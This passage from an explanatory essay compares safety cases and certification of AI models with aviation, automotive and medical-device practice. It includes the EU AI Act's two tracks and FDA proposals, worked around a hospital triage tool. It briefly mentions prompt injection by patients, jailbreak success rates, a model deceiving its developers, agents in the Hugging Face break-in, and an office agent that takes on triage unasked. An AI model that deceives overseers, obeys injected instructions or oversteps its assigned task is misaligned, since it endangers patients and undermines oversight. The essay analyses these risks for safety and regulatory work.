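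One of their examples is a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. The engineers identified two hazards: the emergency services might miss a fire, or they might go to one that doesn't exist. From these, the engineers derived requirements that the service must:

- locate a fire to within 200 metres;
- alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting;
- identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest;
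- raise no more false alarms than current services, which average 52 a month.

These requirements are as checkable as many aviation rules, even though the engineers derived them from hazards instead of receiving them from an authority. This was easier because the satellite has only one job. Habli and colleagues include a place for general-purpose models in their structure, but rely on templates that are only starting to appear. They also point out that a model can't cause harm by itself. Someone who learns from it how to make a biological weapon still needs hostile intentions and the materials. This gives a developer more places to put safeguards, but also more circumstances to consider when listing hazards.

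### How much confidence is left?

Suppose a developer has named five hazards. It is 95% confident that it has controlled each one and 80% confident that the list includes every hazard that matters. If these six claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95⁵ × 0.8, or about 62%. Without the claim that the list is complete, it would be about 77%.

Claims are independent if learning that one is false wouldn't change how likely the others are to be true. Claims are rarely independent in practice because, for example, if one team tested all five hazards with the same software, a mistake in the software could make several claims false at once.

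Even without assuming independence, the probability that all six claims are true is at least 55%, because the doubts add up to 45% (five times 5%, plus 20%). It can't be higher than 80%, the probability of the least certain claim, and it reaches 80% only if the list is incomplete whenever a claim about one of the five hazards is wrong. Overlapping doubts therefore make the whole argument more likely to hold, but they also mean that when it fails, several protections may fail together.

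More testing of the named hazards has a limited effect. If the developer became 99% confident about each of the five, the total would rise from 62% to 76%. Even certainty about all five would raise it only to 80%. Barrett and colleagues suggest that using different arguments for the same claim could also increase confidence. If the developer had a second, independent and equally strong argument about the five hazards, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the two arguments was sound. But both would use the same list, so the total would rise only to 76%.

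The remaining 38% is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance of a disaster, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. But this much doubt can make a very low estimate of risk almost meaningless. Suppose the developer's argument shows that the system meets Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe per year, but the true risk would be 1 in 10,000 if the argument failed. A 38% chance of failure then gives an overall risk of about 1 in 26,000, roughly 380 times the limit.

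Barrett and colleagues did similar calculations for a small part of the cyber template. They imagined a developer that promises to detect a novel attack and take its system offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the system off. They assumed the evidence made these three claims 60%, 90% and 80% likely. Multiplying these probabilities by those of the side-claims, such as that no time is lost between the stages, gave a total confidence of 20%. Adding up the doubts instead gave a lower limit of zero.

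To reach 95% confidence in this fragment, the developer would need about 99.3% in each of its seven components. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult, and a full safety case would have many more components.

It is also unclear where such precise percentages would come from. A high figure after a test may mostly reflect what people already believed. If experts were 90% sure that a model couldn't write a certain kind of malicious software, and a test made them 92% sure, the test added very little. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the *Delphi method*, a structured way of collecting expert estimates, with language models as the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but copies of a model may all overlook the same thing.

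Safety engineers are also sceptical of putting numbers on confidence. In a survey that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed it negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method Barrett and colleagues used, say the totals have little meaning by themselves but can help developers compare arguments or decide where to do more work.

In the example with five hazards, a developer could raise its total confidence from 62% to 77% by not mentioning the completeness claim. More generally, a thorough case with many explicit claims can get a lower total than a careless one. A regulator that set a minimum percentage might therefore encourage developers to leave claims out.

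### Where AI safety cases fall short

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for advanced AI with those in older industries, and finds that developers and AI safety researchers have adopted the term but not much of the method. Many of the AI cases cover only the decision to deploy a system, or include little about how it was developed. An aircraft engine is safe partly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. They also test it, for example against bird strikes, but nobody would accept an engine just because it had not failed during tests.

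This criticism is partly about scope, since Goemans and colleagues chose to write about deployment, and they do include monitoring afterwards. But the break-in at Hugging Face supports the criticism by Feakins and colleagues, because a safety case that started with release would not have covered agents that OpenAI was still evaluating.

Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards thin and inconsistent. Some AI researchers count only catastrophes as hazards, and define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If a developer accidentally trains a model to pursue the wrong goal, it is unclear whether this is a hazard from the start or only once the expected damage passes a billion dollars, and who should decide.

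Feakins and colleagues present their own example in GSN. Its top goal is that the system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact, and the argument covers development, deployment and the period afterwards. This is a clear improvement over a case that begins with the finished model. But the example deals with only two hazardous events, help with weapons and a model that deceives its developers, and they say there are many others. Starting earlier gives developers more chances to reduce a known hazard, but no way to determine when their list of hazards is complete.

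Perhaps the most important criticism is that AI developers have no established standards from which to derive safety requirements. Engineers in other industries can start from obligations in laws and standards. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI also has no equivalent of DO-178C, the aviation software standard, so each developer has to decide for itself when it has done enough. Safety cases were meant to make regulation rely less on detailed rules, but they are easier to judge when someone other than the developer has already written some of those rules.

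### Writing a case to reach a conclusion

Even a well-structured argument can be misleading if its writers started from the conclusion. In 2006, the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. Habli and colleagues cite the official review of the loss as a warning that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that only confirm what an organization already believes.

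Ryan Greenblatt expects the same problem with AI. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, published by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, he argues that researchers who have to write a safety case will look for reasons why a model is safe. He thinks their company will want the case to look as good as possible, and probably wouldn't stop if they failed to produce a good one. He would prefer *risk reports*, which collect the important evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and the views of employees. Independent experts would review each report and comment on anything the company had removed before publication.

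Greenblatt considers the objection that this would be too easy on developers, who control most of the evidence and can avoid looking for bad news. If a developer has to prove that its system is safe, missing evidence counts against it, whereas a risk report with little evidence might seem reassuring. He agrees that developers should have the burden of proof, but he expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would be enough to make governments or companies act. He would include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticize it.

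Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. They describe good practice fairly, but Greenblatt is predicting what companies under commercial pressure will do.

Barrett and colleagues accept that the people who write a safety case will be biased, and propose having other people attack it. The writers would first look for weaknesses themselves. Experts from elsewhere in the company would then try to find more, followed by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. The writers would revise the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which neither lawyer has to be impartial. This kind of review has worked at least once, when outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it might launch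 a missile by accident. Someone involved said it helped that the reviewers weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

In a trial, the prosecutor can demand evidence and the defendant doesn't choose the judge. The comparison suggests that reviews of safety cases need similar protections. If an AI company decides what outside reviewers may see and makes the final decision itself, the reviewers may find serious flaws without changing anything.

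There is little hard evidence about how well safety cases work in any industry. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but people who have spent months writing one may not judge its value impartially. Major accidents are also so rare that it would take many years to find out whether industries that use safety cases have fewer of them.

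## Certifying a model or certifying each application

Reviewers can judge a safety case more easily if they know what people will use the system for. But the AI model inside a product often comes from another company, which trained it without that use in mind. A regulator could ask for evidence about the model, about each application, or about both. Salvador's licensing scheme starts from the model, while product regulators usually start from the application.

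### Approving a part before anyone knows where it will go

An aircraft engine can get a type certificate before anyone has chosen an aircraft for it. Under the US engine rules, the manufacturer must show, among other things, that the engine can ingest birds of certain sizes and that it contains the damage if a fan blade breaks off at full speed. The manufacturer must also write a manual with the engine's limits, installation instructions, and any assumptions in the safety analysis about things the manufacturer doesn't control, such as warning instruments and maintenance checks.

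The aircraft manufacturer must follow these instructions, but it can't rely on the engine's certificate alone. For example, it must design the aircraft to minimize the danger if a spinning part bursts out of the engine. The blade test doesn't cover the much heavier disc that holds the blades, and in 2010 a disc burst on an A380 in flight. McDermid and colleagues cite this kind of accident as an example of a failure with far-reaching effects, because the debris can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines.

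ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, covers parts whose use is even less certain. A company can develop a part as a *safety element out of context*, without knowing which car it will go into. It writes down what it assumes a car maker will need from the part, then designs and tests the part against those assumptions. A car maker that wants to use the part must check each assumption against its own car. If one doesn't hold, somebody has to change the car or the part, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

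McDermid and colleagues find it difficult in practice to certify a model for all its applications at once. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a car maker might fit to every wheel, to the two rear wheels, or to the rear axle with or without a motor on each front wheel. If a motor suddenly stopped, one of these cars might slow down while another pulled to one side. Analysing all the layouts was more complex than analysing one car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor has layouts.

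### A language model in a triage tool

Suppose a supplier sells hospitals a tool that questions patients as they arrive at an emergency department. It sorts patients into three groups: see now, see within an hour, or can wait. A nurse then confirms or changes each patient's group. The tool runs on a general-purpose language model from another company. ISO 26262 doesn't apply to hospitals, but its method helps work out who could provide which evidence. The figures in this example are illustrative.

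| Topic | What the model's developer can show | What the developer must assume | What the supplier must still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The model misses 1% of emergencies in typed English descriptions | Patients type their own symptoms in English | The tool works for this hospital's patients, or passes them to a nurse |
| Format | 99.99% of replies name one of the three groups | The supplier's software rejects any other reply | A rejected reply never removes a patient from the queue |
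| Attacks | How often known tricks make the model ignore its instructions | The supplier keeps its instructions separate from what patients write | Patients can't move themselves up the queue by adding instructions |
| Changes | The same version will stay available for 18 months | The supplier uses that version | The evidence still holds after an update |
| Human check | Nothing | A nurse reads every result before it takes effect | Nurses do this, and correct mistakes, on a busy night |

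The developer's evidence saves the supplier some work, but the supplier can't copy the figures into its own safety case. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 emergencies a year. At a miss rate of 1%, the model would miss ten of them. But in 30% of this hospital's emergencies, a relative or an interpreter describes the symptoms, and the model misses 4% of those. The expected number of misses is then 19 a year (700 × 0.01 + 300 × 0.04).

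The number of missed emergencies then depends on the nurses. If they judge every patient independently and catch 80% of the tool's mistakes, about four missed emergencies remain each year. If they get used to trusting the tool and catch only 40%, about 11 remain. The developer's figure of 1% was correct for the conditions it tested, but no one could have predicted either result from it.

The supplier could run a trial in which the tool assesses patients but nobody sees its answers. By the same calculation as for the email agent, the tool would have to recognize 299 emergencies without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below 1%. This hospital would take about four months to see that many emergencies. A tool that missed 1.9% of them would almost certainly fail the trial. The supplier would need a separate study to find out how nurses behave once they can see the answers.

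### How the EU arrived at two sets of rules

The European Union first tried to regulate AI entirely by application. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces this to EU product law, in which a product's intended purpose determines its requirements. For example, manufacturers of geotextiles, the synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain soil, must follow one standard if the fabric is for a road and another if it is for a dam. In the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, an AI system's purpose likewise determined whether it counted as "high-risk", how accurate it had to be and how its provider should test it.

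This meant nobody could comply when a general-purpose model was put to a high-risk use. The developer couldn't choose training data to suit the people affected, because it didn't know who they would be. A school or local authority using the model would know, but to comply it would need access to the training data and probably the expertise to retrain the model. Boine and Rolnick point out that a geotextile producer can adapt its product to each purpose, whereas a separate model for each purpose would no longer be general-purpose.

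The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, changed its position several times. In November 2021, it proposed that general-purpose systems should not trigger duties by themselves, on the grounds that they had no intended purpose. Anyone who used one for a high-risk purpose would become responsible for it. In May 2022, the Council moved most of the duties back to developers, unless they excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected that developers could simply add this exclusion. That November, the Council left the details to later legislation, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed separate provisions for general-purpose systems and the models behind them.

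The final Act, adopted in 2024, has two tracks. In July 2026, an amendment changed the dates for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | The intended purpose | The model's generality, with extra duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training calculations |
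| Who is mainly responsible | The company that offers the system | The model's developer |
| Main duties | Risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight and appropriate accuracy | Documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| Extra duties for systemic risk | None | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
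| When they apply | From 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists; from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under other EU safety laws | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |

Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of uses, so our supplier would be on the high-risk track and the model's developer on the other. Neither track includes a certificate for the model. For most of the listed uses, the supplier assesses its own system, without the independent finding that an aviation authority makes.

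The developer must give the supplier enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet the supplier's own duties. The minimum set by the Act includes the tasks the model is for, its acceptable-use policy, the size and format of its inputs and outputs, and the kinds of data it was trained on. Once the high-risk duties apply, the two companies must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs.

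This is a little like an engine's installation manual, but the minimum list doesn't include test results or the assumptions behind them. A supplier could therefore learn how long a patient's description can be but not how often the model misses an emergency. The general duty to explain the model's limitations may require more than the list does, but the supplier would have to argue for this in its contract.

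The supplier may also have trouble finding out what it has to prove. Golpayegani and colleagues report that the EU's standards bodies have missed the deadline for publishing the full set of standards meant to explain the Act in detail. Until the full set is published, there is no agreed threshold for "appropriate" accuracy in a triage tool. Golpayegani and colleagues also limited their system for recording AI risks to the high-risk track, because the Act has different risk management processes for systems and models. This suggests that evidence from the two tracks may be hard to connect.

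### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, regulates a language model only as part of a product with a medical purpose. In August 2026, it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that covers ways to assess these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper sets no policy and doesn't address whether the FDA already has the legal powers to do what the paper discusses. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that people and companies sent in hundreds of comments.

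Under the approach in the paper, the FDA would evaluate the finished device as the supplier plans to deploy it, not the model alone. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency took the idea from how medicine trains and assesses its staff. The process would resemble licensing a person, except that it would cover only one job. A supplier would first test the device's skills on benchmarks and then confirm that it works in realistic clinical conditions.

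The benchmarks are fairly close to rows in a compliance checklist. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications, lists ten elements in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A device might have to recognize emergencies, stay within its purpose when users try to push it further, and give consistent answers when someone rephrases a question. The supplier would choose the methods and pass marks before testing, and the human or model graders would have to be independent of both the supplier and the model's developer.

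The FDA would ask for more evidence as the risk increases. It is considering a grid that measures risk by how far the device directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. A device that tells someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would be high on the grid even if it only gives advice, and adding "talk to your doctor" might not lower its position.

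For escalation, the agency is considering both missed emergencies and false alarms. Our triage tool could avoid missing any emergencies by labeling every patient an emergency. If it mislabeled even 10% of the 19,000 patients who weren't emergencies, it would raise 1,900 false alarms, almost twice the number of real emergencies. A requirement that limited only missed emergencies would encourage a supplier to build a tool that raises too many false alarms.

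The discussion paper doesn't explain where a supplier should get its pass marks. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says device companies normally derive them from *design inputs*, the detailed requirements that a design must meet. She criticizes the FDA for not discussing how to write these for a device that gives varying answers and may keep changing, and thinks this question should probably come before questions about risk and testing. I think she is right. Someone still has to write the requirements after the application is chosen, although that choice makes them easier to write.

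Some devices are already going through the existing process. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a device from UpDoc that uses a language model for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. The model handles the conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency also gave "Breakthrough" status in 2026 to at least two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists. The status is meant to speed up development and review, and is not an approval.

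### Confidential files about models

The FDA also wants a way to see evidence that suppliers don't have. It is considering voluntary *master files*, in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model. The file could include where the training data came from, known ways the model fails, results for different groups of patients, and a commitment to report updates. With the developer's permission, a supplier could refer to the file in its own application without reading it.

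A master file could save a lot of repeated work if 50 suppliers used the same model. But Hall Render stresses that filing one wouldn't mean the model was approved for any medical use, and each supplier would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective. The FDA would only hold information about the model, whereas an aviation authority issues an engine certificate after finding that the engine meets a list of requirements.

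If suppliers can't read the file, they also may not know what to test for. The file might record that the model often misunderstands descriptions of children's symptoms, which FDA reviewers would see but our supplier would not. The car maker in ISO 26262 can check the assumptions behind a part only because the part's manufacturer discloses them. Developers may also see little reason to submit a file, which the FDA acknowledges in asking how to make the files useful.

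Updates make it harder to keep model evidence and device evidence consistent. A developer can change a model that suppliers access over the internet, sometimes without the suppliers requesting it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency's interest in contracts and technical controls that would let suppliers detect and respond to these updates. A supplier could repeat its original benchmarks after each update, which should detect a decline in the skills they measure but not new problems elsewhere.

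The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could reveal hazards nobody had listed, but some patients would encounter them first. Lenz says the agency has, in her experience, been reluctant to make this trade for other devices. Covington thinks formal guidance could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance followed only years later.

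### The case for certifying applications

The main argument for certifying applications is that the same behaviour can be harmless in one application and dangerous in another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. A model that writes a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or use it to steal passwords. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, similarly argued in 2023 that assessors should define an AI system's operational design domain before they assess its risks.

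McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it might have to limit its force because it touches frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, it might matter more that maintenance staff can switch off its autonomy before they approach. Someone who tested the robot without knowing where it would work couldn't tell which requirement was more important.

Context can also change what a test result means. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to bypass AI models' safeguards succeed tens of per cent of the time in some evaluations, while safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or fewer. Whether the models' failure rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a failure. If someone tricks our triage tool into writing a poem, the software rejects it because it isn't one of the three groups. The same weakness in an agent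 that pays invoices could lead to large financial losses.

Certifying a model for a stated purpose can miss serious dangers, though. Boine and Rolnick cite researchers who took an open-source model for discovering drugs and reversed the part that steered it away from toxic chemicals. It then found 40,000 potential chemical weapons. A regulator could have approved the model for drug discovery, with good evidence for every requirement, and learned nothing about this danger. Boine and Rolnick also point out that models can cause harm in settings that don't look risky. For example, a companion chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen of England.

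### The case for certifying models

Some abilities are dangerous whatever the developer says the model is for. If a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, the supplier of a triage tool built on it is not equipped to find this out and has little reason to look. It makes more sense for the developer to test for such abilities once, with the right specialists, than for every supplier to try. The EU's extra duties for models with systemic risk follow this reasoning.

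Regulators of particular industries may not be able to do this work either. McDermid and colleagues give the example of AI that plans ships' voyages, for which the British and American coastguard agencies would be responsible. They think such agencies lack the legal powers and the capacity to deal with the safety of the underlying models.

Another argument is that a flaw in a model can reach every product that uses it. Suppose 50 hospitals each see 1,000 emergencies a year, and an update to the model behind their triage tools raises the share of emergencies the tools miss from 1% to 2%. Each hospital would have ten more missed emergencies a year, less than one a month, and might not notice. Across all 50 there would be 500 more. Somebody would spot the increase quickly only if the hospitals reported incidents by model as well as by product.

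If an engine type develops a fault, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive for that engine, whichever aircraft it is on. To do the same for AI models, a regulator would need a record of which products use which model and version. That record would be useful even if the regulator never certified a model.

But evidence about a model's dangerous abilities still depends on assumptions about how people will use it. Habli and colleagues discuss a threshold for models that significantly help non-experts develop known biological threats. This threshold in effect assumes that the public can use the model as a source of knowledge. The same model would pose a very different risk if its developer offered it only inside a triage tool with three possible outputs. A model's certificate would therefore need to state who can use the model and with what safeguards, much as an engine's manual states how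 to install the engine.

### Joining the two kinds of evidence

McDermid and colleagues call work on general-purpose models "upstream" safety and work on particular applications "downstream" safety, and they want evidence to pass from one to the other. Along with Habli and colleagues, they propose a layered safety case in which the general-purpose model has its own argument. For our triage tool, the developer could provide that argument, and the supplier would be responsible for the rest.

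To connect the arguments, McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers identify general ways their models go wrong, which they call "deviation classes". Engineers would then ask how each could appear in a particular application, as they do with the guide words in HAZOP. One example is *distributional shift*, in which a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. For a self-driving car, engineers might ask whether the differences between French and German road signs could cause a crash. Our supplier might ask whether the model learned mainly from descriptions of adults and would therefore underestimate how sick a baby is.

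This would give application teams a better starting point for their hazard lists, without asking developers to predict every use. But McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative and say it needs more research. This approach also wouldn't find problems that appear only when a model interacts with a particular hospital's software and staff.

The York researchers also worry that protections may fail together. Suppose our supplier adds a second AI model to check the first one's decisions. If both came from the same underlying model, they could easily miss the same heart attack. Even two different models may share weaknesses if their developers trained them on the same data. The supplier would need to know enough about both models to judge whether they were independent, and only their developers could provide that information.

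Splitting the evidence also risks each company leaving a hazard to the other. The developer might assume that the supplier will send anyone who mentions suicide straight to a nurse, while the supplier assumes that the model has been trained for such conversations. Both safety cases could still look complete. A shared table of assumptions, like the one for the triage tool, would help because the supplier would have to accept or reject each entry, but someone would still have to think of including suicide.

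### Agents that choose their own tools and tasks

Certifying applications works less well for an agent with no fixed job. Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent for office work, and a manager asks it to clear a backlog of messages. Some are from patients describing symptoms, so the agent sorts them by urgency and tells a few patients they can wait. It is now doing triage, although neither the company that sold it nor the manager chose that purpose.

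Under the EU's AI Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the duties of that track. It is unclear whether the manager did this by asking for help with messages. In the United States, paperwork and care coordination may fall outside the FDA's powers, but the agency suggests it would have further questions about an agent that takes clinically significant action or controls a medical device. Hall Render advises companies to consider both what they claim about their products and what the products will realistically do. According to Innolitics, the FDA would also consider both for long conversations, which can start with general information and drift into instructions.

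Evidence about the model becomes more important for such an agent, because its stated use no longer limits what it might attempt. A developer can test how well the agent plans, whether it detects when a tool has failed, and whether it asks a person before doing something irreversible. The hospital would also need results for the agent with the instructions, tools and permissions it will have in use, because the instructions and software around a model can greatly change its behaviour, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in.

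Combining the two kinds of evidence works best if the list of tools stays fixed. The developer could state which tools it tested, and the hospital could allow only those and check that its own versions behave the same way. But an agent that can write software or connect to new services can add tools after these checks. The hospital would therefore need a separate program, which the agent can't change, to block any tool that isn't on the list.
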